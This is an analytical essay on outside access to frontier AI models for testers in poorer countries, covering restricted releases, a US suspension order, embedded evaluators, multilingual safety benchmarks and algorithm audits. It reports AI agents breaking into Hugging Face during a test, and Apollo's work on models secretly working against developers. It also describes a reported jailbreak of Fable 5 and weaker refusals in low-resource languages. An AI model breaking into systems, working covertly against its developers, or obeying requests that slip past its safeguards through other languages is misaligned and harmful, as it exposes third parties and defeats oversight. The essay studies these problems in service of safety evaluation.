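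### Who got Mythos

Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find weaknesses in their own software before attackers did. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Access widened slowly. In April, British banks were due to get access next, and in May Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the White House had opposed a plan to expand the programme. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

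India is the only poorer country known to be among them. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal lists it alongside Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic's announcement names no countries, so the rest of the list may include other poorer ones. Even in India, fewer than ten organisations had access at first, officials said in Myind's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026). These organisations worked in cybersecurity, telecoms, banking and finance, and did not include the country's big IT services firms.

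Anthropic chose partners whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Only four African countries have that many inhabitants, and a payment system that everyone in Kenya used would fall well short. The figure is not a formal threshold, but it helps explain why a small country might struggle to be included.

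The partners' role is not to check Mythos. A bank that scans its own code with Mythos learns mostly about that code. A Kenyan bank would have been safer if it had joined, but Kenyans would still have known little about how the model behaves.

Security teams and life scientists can apply for the current version, Mythos 5.2, through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 3,000 Amharic exchanges would cost about $160 if questions and answers were equally long and the model did no hidden reasoning. The group could probably afford that, but it is neither a security team nor a laboratory. Its best hope is that Anthropic's June announcement lists "safety testers" among the groups the company wants to prioritise in future expansions.

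The group doesn't need Mythos for the pregnancy test. Anthropic also sells Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its answers in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Fable should misread an Amharic idiom about as often as Mythos does.

The restriction limits outside scrutiny of severe risks. Suppose a tester in Kano asks Fable in Hausa how to grow a dangerous bacterium, and it refuses. She learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not what the model would have told her without them. The African biosecurity specialists included in Ireri and colleagues' division of labour would have to rely on the developer or an American evaluator to tell them what the model can do.

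### Nineteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models, for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. Its older models remained available.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix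 its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen the model find this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent legal process. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic had already refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, and the Pentagon had then labelled the company a supply chain risk. That dispute makes it harder to tell how much the order had to do with the jailbreak.

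The government first let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Few people depended on Fable 5, which had been public for barely a week. But if the group in Bahir Dar had started its Amharic test on the model that Wednesday and had 1,000 of its 3,000 answers by Friday evening, it would have had to wait until July for the rest. The safeguards had changed by then, so the remaining answers would have come from a slightly different product, and it would have been safer to start the test again.

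The next order could be worse for people outside the United States. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not demand a general shutdown. Anthropic presumably shut everyone out because it had no quick way to tell its American users from the others. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey an order by cutting off only foreigners. Its American customers would then have no reason to object, and theirs are the complaints most likely to sway the US government.

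Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council's Africa Center, compares the affair to the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and some of its companies sold weakened products abroad. She thinks AI could go the same way, with the full model available at home and a weaker one abroad. Testers in Lagos would then be examining a different model from the one Americans use. Their results would still be useful to Nigerians, but they would be weaker evidence of what the full model can do, and its developer could more easily dismiss them.

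### Evaluators inside the companies

A few outsiders gained much deeper access in the same year. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, as is usual, but could also read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test. The evaluation group Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access.

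Anthropic went first, announcing in October that it had given six METR employees desks, company equipment and roughly the access its own risk teams have. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

In the first result, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep information from other developers who could use it to go faster. Readers in both Nairobi and New York can therefore see METR's conclusion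 but have to trust METR for much of the evidence behind it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators. The table draws on announcements by the evaluators and OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes parts of these announcements. OpenAI can also ask any of the evaluators to redact confidential information.

| Evaluator | Home | What it examines at OpenAI | What limits its reports |
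| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Berkeley | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | It covers one run, within agreed access |
| Apollo Research | London | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It can use what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | United States | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults are | It may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
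| Goodfire | San Francisco | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

Neither company has named an evaluator from a poorer country. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, an American non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is in early talks with several other organisations but names only Hugging Face, so an African or Indian group could still be added. None of the work in the table covers how models behave in Hausa or in a clinic.

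Critics say that even these evaluators see too little. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six-week pilot is not comparable to employee-like access.

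SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is small, has close social ties to the AI companies, and keeps its access only as long as Anthropic allows. The last objection seems to me the hardest to answer.

 
METR did at least tell its readers how much Anthropic had removed, which a captive evaluator might not have done.

### Arguments over restriction

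The simplest argument for restricting the strongest models is that people could misuse them. A model that found 10,000 serious weaknesses for defenders could also find them for thieves, and Juelich's interviews suggest that armed groups try whatever chatbots they can get.

Security is another reason. An outside tester may use its own computers and network to run a model, and an attacker who can't get into Anthropic may try the tester instead. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A four-person NGO that shares one office and two laptops can't keep a model secret from the rest of its staff.

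Vetting also costs money. Checking a small group in a country where Anthropic has no staff probably takes longer than checking a well-known bank, and the company gains less from it. These are reasons to choose testers carefully, but they don't show that a carefully chosen team in Nairobi would be riskier than one in Berkeley. Restriction may also help only briefly, since in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

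The Indonesian writer Tuhu Nugraha makes the opposing case in Modern Diplomacy. When a company shares a dangerous model with only a few recipients, they have time to prepare, while everyone else faces the consequences later. Countries without access also have no say in what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable. Abdillahi worries about dependence, because a single government could cut off a whole continent's access without warning or appeal.

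Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, raised a related worry at the UN Security Council on 23 September. He took calls to slow the development of frontier AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" that lets a few countries or companies control the technology. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects similar statements from that week. Bangladesh wanted affordable access and technology transfer, and DR Congo backed a fund to build capacity. These are mostly requests to use AI, and a government could get everything it asked for without any local researcher testing a restricted model.

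### Ways to share access

Abdillahi's most urgent proposal is for African governments to bargain as a bloc, through the African Union or regional bodies. She wants them to have a formal role in discussions about restoring access, because building their own infrastructure would take years.

According to *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, a post on the blog of the technology company SoftwareSeni, Anthropic left even the EU's cybersecurity agency out of Glasswing at launch. Weeks of negotiation followed, because no EU law obliges a company to give public agencies access to a model. The African Union has a much smaller market to bargain with. Its members have cobalt and other minerals, which DR Congo and South Africa both brought up at the UN, but these are more likely to sway the US government than Anthropic.

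Speed is also a problem. The June suspension lasted 19 days, and the 55 member states probably couldn't have agreed on a letter in that time. They would need to settle terms before the next order, such as advance notice and a right to finish tests already under way. They would also have to ask for places for independent testers, because otherwise access would probably go to ministries, which have so far shown little interest in frontier models.

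Hosting models on African servers does not guarantee access to them. American export controls generally follow the technology and the company, as Abdillahi notes, so an order could apply to a server in Nairobi as easily as to one in Virginia. Requiring local hosting might also keep some companies out of the market. A local server also doesn't improve scrutiny by itself, because a tester nearby still sees only the answers that the company lets her see. Chinese suppliers are outside Washington's control, but Abdillahi points out that relying on them would mean depending on another foreign government, and their models have their own content controls. Open-weight models avoid part of that problem.

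An African researcher could also spend six months at an evaluator such as METR or Transluce. She would learn methods that nobody publishes in full and bring languages that the evaluator probably lacks. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With a team that small, one more researcher would help considerably.

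But OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends, and an order like June's would have barred her even if she was working in California. Confidentiality rules would stop her from telling her colleagues at home much of what she saw. Her own group would lose a quarter of its staff while she was away, perhaps permanently if the evaluator offers her a job.

A cheaper option would be for outsiders to write tests and people with access to run them. In a hypothetical example, a group in Kano writes 200 requests that a model should refuse, in Hausa and in English, and sends them to an evaluator. The evaluator runs them on a restricted model and reports that the model gave dangerous help 2 times in English and 20 times in Hausa. The group gets its finding without access to the model or its answers, which might be dangerous. Transluce's agreement already lets it run some of its own tests on the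 models it can access, so in principle it could run other people's tests too.

This remedy has some practical difficulties. Someone has to judge whether a Hausa answer would help an attacker, and a translation program may get that wrong. The evaluator would need a Hausa speaker whom the company has approved, so the remedy works best alongside a secondment. The requests also pass through the company's computers, and the company could train the model to refuse those 200 without fixing the underlying weakness, so the group should keep some back for later. If OpenAI uses the model only internally, Transluce can't publish the result at all.

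The evaluators would also have to find time for tests from elsewhere. They have weeks or months at each company to answer agreed questions, and OpenAI decides whether they get further access. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The proposal could include setting aside a few days of each assessment for these tests, which would be a very small burden on Anthropic.

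## Do tests built in poorer countries find failures that developers miss?

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation has warned that an AI model could misunderstand a woman who says her waters have broken. In Malawi, where Sibande comes from, the local way of saying this literally means "I have thrown away water". A model that relies on the literal meaning would take this for a spill and miss what a midwife would recognise as an emergency. Sibande gave the example in New Delhi in February 2026, at the launch of a network of groups that want to catch such failures. *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (Digital Watch, 2026) contains the transcript.

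### Why behaviour changes with language

A model learns to refuse harmful requests largely from examples that people write and grade. According to *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, developers create and check their safety methods almost entirely in English and other languages with plenty of text. What the model learns carries over to Hausa only as far as it treats a Hausa sentence and its English equivalent as the same request, which it does less reliably because it has seen much less Hausa. It may then help with something it would refuse in English, refuse a harmless question, or misunderstand the request. Cultures also differ in what they consider harmful.

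Developers who test mostly in English will see little of this. Abhishek Singh, of the Indian government's AI programme, said at the launch that India has 22 official languages but lacks specific benchmarks for them.

Speakers of the same language may also speak it very differently. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, pointed out that Swahili differs between Mombasa and Nairobi, where many people use Sheng, a street language that mixes Swahili and English. In Indonesia, Muhammad Falensi Azmi and colleagues found in 2025 that models built for Indonesian often gave unsafe answers, particularly in colloquial speech and in local languages such as Javanese.

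Tests of written answers would miss failures caused by a system's voice. Chair described a farm-advice service that speaks to women in a man's voice. Where violence against women is common and nobody has consulted the community, the voice itself could make matters worse.

### What the experiments found

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test in African languages. It covers ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba, with about 1,000 test prompts in each. Roughly half are harmful requests, and the rest are harmless ones about the same situations. Three native speakers labelled each prompt safe or unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then marked 2,500 responses from each of ten models, and people checked a sample of its marks. The table gives the marks, out of 100, for five of the models. The first two are commercial and the others are open-weight.

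| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The best commercial model is now almost as safe in African languages as in English, although it still writes noticeably worse in them. The safety gap remains wide in small open-weight models. In Hausa, Qwen3.5 4B, from 2026, does hardly better than Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. A firm in Nairobi that runs a small model to save money would benefit little from OpenAI's progress.

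The marks for GPT-5.6 Luna may be too high, because the judge model comes from the same company and judge models tend to favour text like their own. The marks also average over harmful and harmless requests, so the shortfall on the harmful ones could be nearly twice as large. The ten models do not include those that the big companies released in autumn 2026, so the figures may not apply to them.

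Azime and colleagues also found that models often failed to help with a dangerous request only because their answer was garbled or incomplete. A test that counted unhelpful answers as safe would therefore give a model a better safety score for writing bad Twi. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports the same problem in Yoruba. The study tested six models on 400 English prompts and their translations into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and people labelled the answers for harm, helpfulness and comprehension. Most of the models refused less often in the two Nigerian languages than in English. In Yoruba, much of the apparent safety came from models failing to understand the question. If a developer improves such a model's Yoruba without improving its safeguards, this accidental protection will disappear.

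*LSR* (2026), published in March, seven months before AfriGuard, found a far larger gap than GPT-5.6 Luna's. Models refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, another Nigerian language. The difference between the two results is weak evidence that models improved over the summer, because LSR's figures cover only refusals of harmful requests, while AfriGuard's marks cover all kinds of answers.

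For South Asia, *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models with the same 500 prompts in each of 12 languages. The prompts covered subjects including caste, religion, health and politics, and some were harmless questions. GPT-4o graded all 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous, and 18 bilingual people checked 5% of them. A model's responses to the same prompt got the same grade in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time, though this figure needs careful interpretation.

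Twelve matching grades is a demanding standard, so this result doesn't show that safety is almost random. If each response independently had an 85% chance of getting the prompt's usual grade, all 12 would get it only 14% of the time. On a looser measure, the models' consistency ranged from 58% to 85%. Under the guidelines, graders could also call a clear refusal either "safe" or a "refusal", so two equally harmless answers could count as a disagreement.

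Pattnayak and Chowdhuri cut off every response at 200 tokens, which may also have distorted the results. Less of an answer fits within that limit in languages that need more tokens per word, and the graders' guidelines classed incomplete answers as ambiguous. This could explain some of the ambiguous answers in Odia, where one model's rate reached 54%.

Even so, the weaker models, Qwen 1.5 and Mistral 7B, gave unsafe answers to nearly half of all prompts, compared with under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. Mistral also refused 62% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. All of these models are now old. In both Africa and South Asia, though, the choice of model mattered at least as much as the language, which is useful for a clinic to know before it signs a contract.

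### Translated and native-built tests

The cheapest way to make a test in another language is to translate an English one. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus to translate 199 harmful English prompts into five Indian languages, and native speakers checked a small sample. A native-built test instead starts from what people in a particular place say and need, and local speakers write the questions and marking rules.

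Suppose a team wants to test Sibande's emergency in Chichewa, Malawi's main language. The English question is "My waters have broken. What should I do?", and a model passes if it tells the woman to go to a health facility immediately. A careless translation would be literally about water breaking, which no Malawian mother would say. The model may well recognise the English idiom, give the right advice and pass.

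For the native-built item, a midwife in Lilongwe uses the phrase she hears from mothers, the one about throwing water away. The marking rule is the same, but this time the model fails because its answer is that the woman should fetch more water. A developer who used only the translated item would conclude that the model was safe for pregnant women in Malawi. The midwife would probably also add versions that no English question bank contains, such as a message from the woman's sister, half in English and without punctuation.

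A good translator would have chosen the local phrase, making the two items identical. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri told their translators to preserve the meaning rather than the words, and reviewers replaced only 28 of the 720 translations they checked. But translators don't choose the questions. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in 2024 that about 28% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used benchmark, depended on culturally specific knowledge, most of it Western. Even when translated perfectly into Chichewa, such a question mainly tests what the model knows about America.

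Translated tests have one advantage, which is that the questions are the same in every language. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in English and 50% of the same requests in Igbo, the language is the likely cause. If midwives in Lilongwe and Lagos each write their own questions, one set may be harder than the other. A group that can afford it should write its questions locally and then translate them into English for comparison.

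AfriGuard falls between the two. xAI's model Grok 3 generated scenarios for each country, in English, and three people from that country judged whether they were plausible and culturally authentic. Grok then wrote the prompts, Google's software translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations. Azime and colleagues chose Grok partly because the safeguards of some other models stopped those models from writing about sensitive topics. Their method also spared people from inventing hundreds of hateful or violent requests. However, reviewers who correct a machine's sentences may accept a correct sentence that nobody would type, and they may not notice what is missing, so AfriGuard could have overlooked the phrase about throwing water away.

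Researchers working in richer countries led the work on some of these tests. AfriGuard's two lead authors belong to Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages, but they work at a German university. Their colleagues are in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Senegal and elsewhere. *IndicSafe*'s two authors work for Oracle in the United States. The local contribution often comes from the people who check and label, such as the 30 annotators and translators whom Azime and colleagues thank by name.

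### Testing on a small budget

Ireri and colleagues advise groups with little money to start with free tools. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is open-source software for building tests that other groups can repeat. Control Arena serves a similar purpose for models that act as agents, such as one asked to plan with scarce resources. Neither tool includes questions in Hausa, and a test designed for a stable connection and plentiful data may miss faults that appear only when these are lacking.

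They also recommend cheap screening, in which small models handle most tasks and expensive ones handle only the difficult cases. They put the API bill for a project that needs 50 million output tokens at up to $6,000 a month, but at their quoted price of $10 per million tokens, 50 million tokens cost $500. Graders usually cost more than the API, as in the Amharic test, so it makes sense to design the screening to save graders' time.

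Suppose a group has 600 questions in Hausa and wants to ask a model each one 20 times. One grader who spends two minutes on each of the 12,000 answers needs 400 hours. If the group first asks each question only twice, grading takes 40 hours. If 90 of the questions produce at least one bad answer, asking each of those another 20 times adds 60 hours of grading, for a total of 100.

Screening with two attempts finds common faults but misses most rare ones. Two attempts have a 75% chance of revealing a fault that occurs half the time, but only a 19% chance of revealing one that occurs one time in ten. For questions where a single wrong answer could kill somebody, the group should ask all 20 times from the start.

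Groups can save more by sharing what they build. Azime and colleagues have published their dataset and trained a small program that recognises refusals in African languages. It scored over 90 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, while an existing multilingual program scored under 70. A group in Kano could use such a program to find the refusals among thousands of Hausa answers, then have people read the rest. Azime and colleagues also trained filters that sort safe prompts from unsafe ones and, with only 270 million parameters, are small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Ireri and colleagues suggest that groups without powerful computers pool their demand and rent a shared cluster.

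Testers can run out of time before they run out of money. Ireri and colleagues note that a highly local test may be more accurate but arrive too late to affect a decision. For example, a health ministry choosing a chatbot in March would find 50 decent test questions in February more useful than 1,000 excellent ones in the summer.

A test can also involve too little work. In *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) put 1,704 templated questions to Llama-3 8B, asking for figures such as each country's AI investment in 2025. Hung treated the model's frequent "I don't know" answers as evidence of a gap in its knowledge of poorer countries. But Llama-3 came out in April 2024, so "I don't know" was the right answer to questions about 2025. Each country got only eight questions, and Angola was among both the 30 countries with the most refusals and the 20 with the most factual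 answers. One person with a script can ask all the questions in a day, but checking the answers takes much longer. Hung had not yet checked whether the figures the model gave were true.

### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

The network that Sibande helped to launch aims to reduce the isolation of groups doing such work. The Global Center on AI Governance describes it as led by civil society and lists 15 members from Africa, India and Latin America, among them Derechos Digitales and the Masakhane hub. The list also includes an AI lab of Cognizant, a large American IT company. Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, presented five projects and said they would start within the coming year.

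| Project | Partners named at the launch | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multilingual benchmarks | Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project | To compare how models perform in different languages |
| Taxonomy of gender harms | GxD Hub and the Global Center on AI Governance | To support a better database of incidents |
| Procurement | None | To help governments use evaluation results when they buy AI |
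| Evaluation methods | ITS Rio | To develop methods that suit poorer countries, starting with effects on jobs |
| Health information | None | To find out whether language models meet clinicians' needs |

The choice of projects is sensible because a benchmark is useful only if somebody acts on the results. A government that refuses to buy a chatbot until it has been tested in Hausa has more influence than an NGO that writes a letter. The health project could include questions like the midwife's.

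The network does not appear to have published a finished benchmark, procurement guide or health evaluation yet. It promised only to start within a year, by February 2027, so it is too early to call this a failure. Work on gender harms is under way in Cape Town. In May, Digital Futures Lab's newsletter *Issue #32* (2026) introduced a project that was not among the original five, a Global South AI Safety Report on how people in these countries use AI and what harm results. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, had suggested such a report at the launch, and the network hopes to publish it before the next AI summit, in Switzerland in 2027.

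### Could developers do this themselves?

Developers have advantages, since they can test a model before anyone uses it and can pay as many Hausa speakers as they like. At the launch, Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said the company wanted careful, community-led evaluations for thousands of languages and would do more multilingual testing under commitments made at the same summit.

The published experiments do not prove that developers had missed anything. Researchers had reported by 2023 that safeguards were weaker in low-resource languages, so the companies have known about the general problem for years. Weak incentives are at least part of the difficulty. Cognizant's Amir Banifatemi said at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe", and that companies will not give safety enough attention until it becomes a cost. Outsiders can contribute specific test sentences that a developer's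 staff would not think of, and publish results that a ministry or newspaper can use. As with restricted models, local groups could write the questions and developers could run them before every release, provided somebody independent checked the scores.

A harder problem is that published tests become less reliable over time. Once AfriGuard is online, the next model's training data may include it, and a high score may mean only that the model has seen the questions. Azime and colleagues intended about half of their prompts for training. After training on such material, one small model's score for telling safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8. The test used new scenarios, but Grok wrote both the training and test scenarios and Google translated them, so the model may have learned their style as well as how to tell safe from unsafe. Keeping questions private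 helps, but it prevents other groups from checking or reusing them.

A small group also cannot test everything. Chair said that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that Masakhane is working on 50. The midwives' wages for the Amharic pregnancy test would be about $800. At that rate, wages for one round of the same test would be about $40,000 in 50 languages and $1.6 million in 2,000. Crampton said that testing once before a release is not enough because a model's behaviour can shift, so somebody would have to pay for repeated rounds. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but an NGO could not. For some of the smaller languages, an NGO might not even find two midwives to do the grading.

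Sibande wants safety evaluation to become routine whenever someone deploys a system, which would make the task more manageable. A foundation that pays for a chatbot in a Malawian clinic would have it tested in the two or three languages the clinic's patients speak. This would not help someone who uses ChatGPT directly in a small language, but it would cover some of the most dangerous uses first.

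Several networks may also end up doing the same work. At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, whose centre is one of the network's founders, complained that there were "just too many of these initiatives", mentioning others in Africa and China and one at the UN. He asked how many networks the Gates Foundation would want to pay for. The UN's network of centres for building AI skills was promoting itself at the same summit, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. The summit also announced a Trusted AI Commons, which Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) describes as a repository of tools, benchmarks and best practices.

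Some repetition is useful because a second group may catch the first one's mistakes. But AfriGuard, *LSR* and the red-teaming study all tested Yoruba, and none tested Chichewa.

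## What have independent audits found, and why are there so few?

A test like AfriGuard shows how a model answers researchers who question it directly. But a patient uses a whole service, which combines the model with a firm's own instructions, a database, perhaps a translation program, and a nurse who may or may not read the answers. An audit can examine the whole service, but audits are very rare in poorer countries.

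In a count published in July 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments from the past decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms, often without learning who runs them or whether they are still in use.

### What the count includes

Galdon Clavell and Magaard use "audit" to mean an independent, documented examination of the training data, behaviour or effects of a particular system that is in use or nearly in use. This excludes journalism, advocacy, policy maps and ratings of a country's readiness for AI. Hung's "global audit" of Llama-3 would not qualify either, because it tested the bare model rather than a service built on it. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would also not qualify, because it covers an organisation's procedures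 rather than what its systems do.

The number of audits depends on how one counts. The paper describes six published audits, but three are academic studies of commercial face and speech recognition in India, not of public systems. It also describes looser work, such as Fundación Karisma's analysis of Colombia's welfare scoring, which the group did without the data or the code. GobLab, a laboratory at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, has assessed more than a dozen government models, and Eticas has assessed thirteen systems with GIZ, the German development agency. Counting each of these separately would bring the total above thirty, which would still be very small for regions where most of the world's people live.

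Eticas has a financial interest in finding a shortage of audits, because its commercial arm sells them. Its list also omits some work by others. In 2022, during Ethiopia's civil war, the British NGO Global Witness submitted 12 advertisements containing hate speech in Amharic to Facebook. Facebook approved all of them, and Global Witness withdrew them before anyone saw them. This independent test of a particular system in use arguably meets the definition of an audit, yet the paper reports no published audits from sub-Saharan Africa.

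Another omission is Derechos Digitales' *AI and Inclusion*, a detailed study of Chile's Child Alert System based on official documents and interviews. It is one of four studies, and a Derechos Digitales comparison covers the other three, from Brazil, Colombia and Uruguay. Under Eticas's rules these would probably count as analyses, like Karisma's. A thorough search in Portuguese, Hindi or Indonesian might well find more, but hardly enough to change the overall conclusion.

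### The model that ranked children

Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a model that a Latin American ministry used to find children at risk. An international institution had paid for the system and prompted the audit. Eticas got broad access to the data under a confidentiality agreement and delivered its report in March 2020. The institutions that commissioned the report never released it, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard summarise the findings without naming the country.

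The country is probably Chile. The audited model covered 3.9 million children and used 280 variables, the same figures Derechos Digitales gives for Chile's Child Alert System. Chilean officials also told Derechos Digitales that the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) was paying Eticas to audit that system. Chile is a high-income country, but the findings don't depend on its wealth.

Each month the model ranked children by risk, using records about each child and their parents, household and neighbourhood. Local childhood offices in pilot areas received the list, with alerts for the top 5%. In Chile, a case manager then contacts the family and offers help, which the family can refuse.

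Officials described the score as the risk that somebody would violate a child's rights. No database records that directly, so the developers needed a stand-in. They tried five and chose entry into a programme that separates a child from the family, because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme, for instance because it has no places or their case never reaches the agency. The model therefore gave high scores to children who resembled the agency's past cases, and was likely to miss those whom the state had never noticed.

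On the developers' main measure of quality, the model scored 0.94 out of 1. The table shows what that meant for 100,000 children, given that the state later separates about 3 in 1,000 from their families and that the model identified 73% of those.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later separated | 219 | 81 | 300 |
| Not separated | 4,781 | 94,919 | 99,700 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

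About 96% of the alerts are false, or 22 false alerts for every correct one. The model also misses 81 of the 300 children. Galdon Clavell and Magaard focus on the missed children and do not calculate how many alerts are false. The developers' own report, which Derechos Digitales obtained through a transparency request, did not give a false-positive rate either.

The 0.94 is the "area under the ROC curve", the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who is later separated above a randomly chosen child who is not. On average, a child who is later separated ranks below 6% of the 99,700 other children, or about 6,000, which is more than the whole list of alerts. Most of the 300 children who are later separated still make the list, because the average includes a minority who rank very far down.

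The score does not depend on how rare separation is, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard are imprecise when they write that rarity inflates it. If half of all children were later separated, the score could still be 0.94, and with the same error rates more than nine in ten alerts would be correct. A score of 0.94 also does not mean "94% accurate". A model that never raised an alert would be correct for 99.7% of the children but would miss every child who was later separated.

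The model still did much better than chance, since 5,000 children picked at random would include about 15 of the 300, not 219. And because separation is only a stand-in for harm, some of the 4,781 families might have welcomed help. The Chilean developers argued that a high score was not very worrying because it led only to voluntary services. That is a fair point about false alerts, although a family that never asked for help may be frightened or ashamed when an official calls. But it doesn't address the 81 children the model missed, whom a caseworker may neglect because she trusts the 0.94. Eticas recommended that the ministry give its staff the 73% figure instead.

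The audit also found that Indigenous children received higher risk scores than others, even though the developers had left indigenous status out of the model. Other variables presumably carried much of the same information, and the omission only made the difference harder to monitor. Children who were citizens were rated high-risk at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children, possibly because many migrant children lack an identity number and hardly appear in the records. Children with a relative who had passed through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to be rated high-risk.

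Scores also rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell. Eticas already had a view before the audit, having warned publicly when the government announced the system that it would work as a detector of poverty. The figures are consistent with that view but do not prove it, because the Chilean authorities do separate poor children from their families more often. A model can predict those separations accurately and still direct caseworkers to the wrong families if rich families hide harm better.

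The strangest finding was that the model scored groups of children who were missing from its training data. The developers needed two years of follow-up before a child turned 18, so they trained it only on children up to 15. The model still scored those aged 16 and 17, because the developers assumed they were much like those aged 14 and 15. Children with no information about their parents were also missing from the training data, and the model scored them too.

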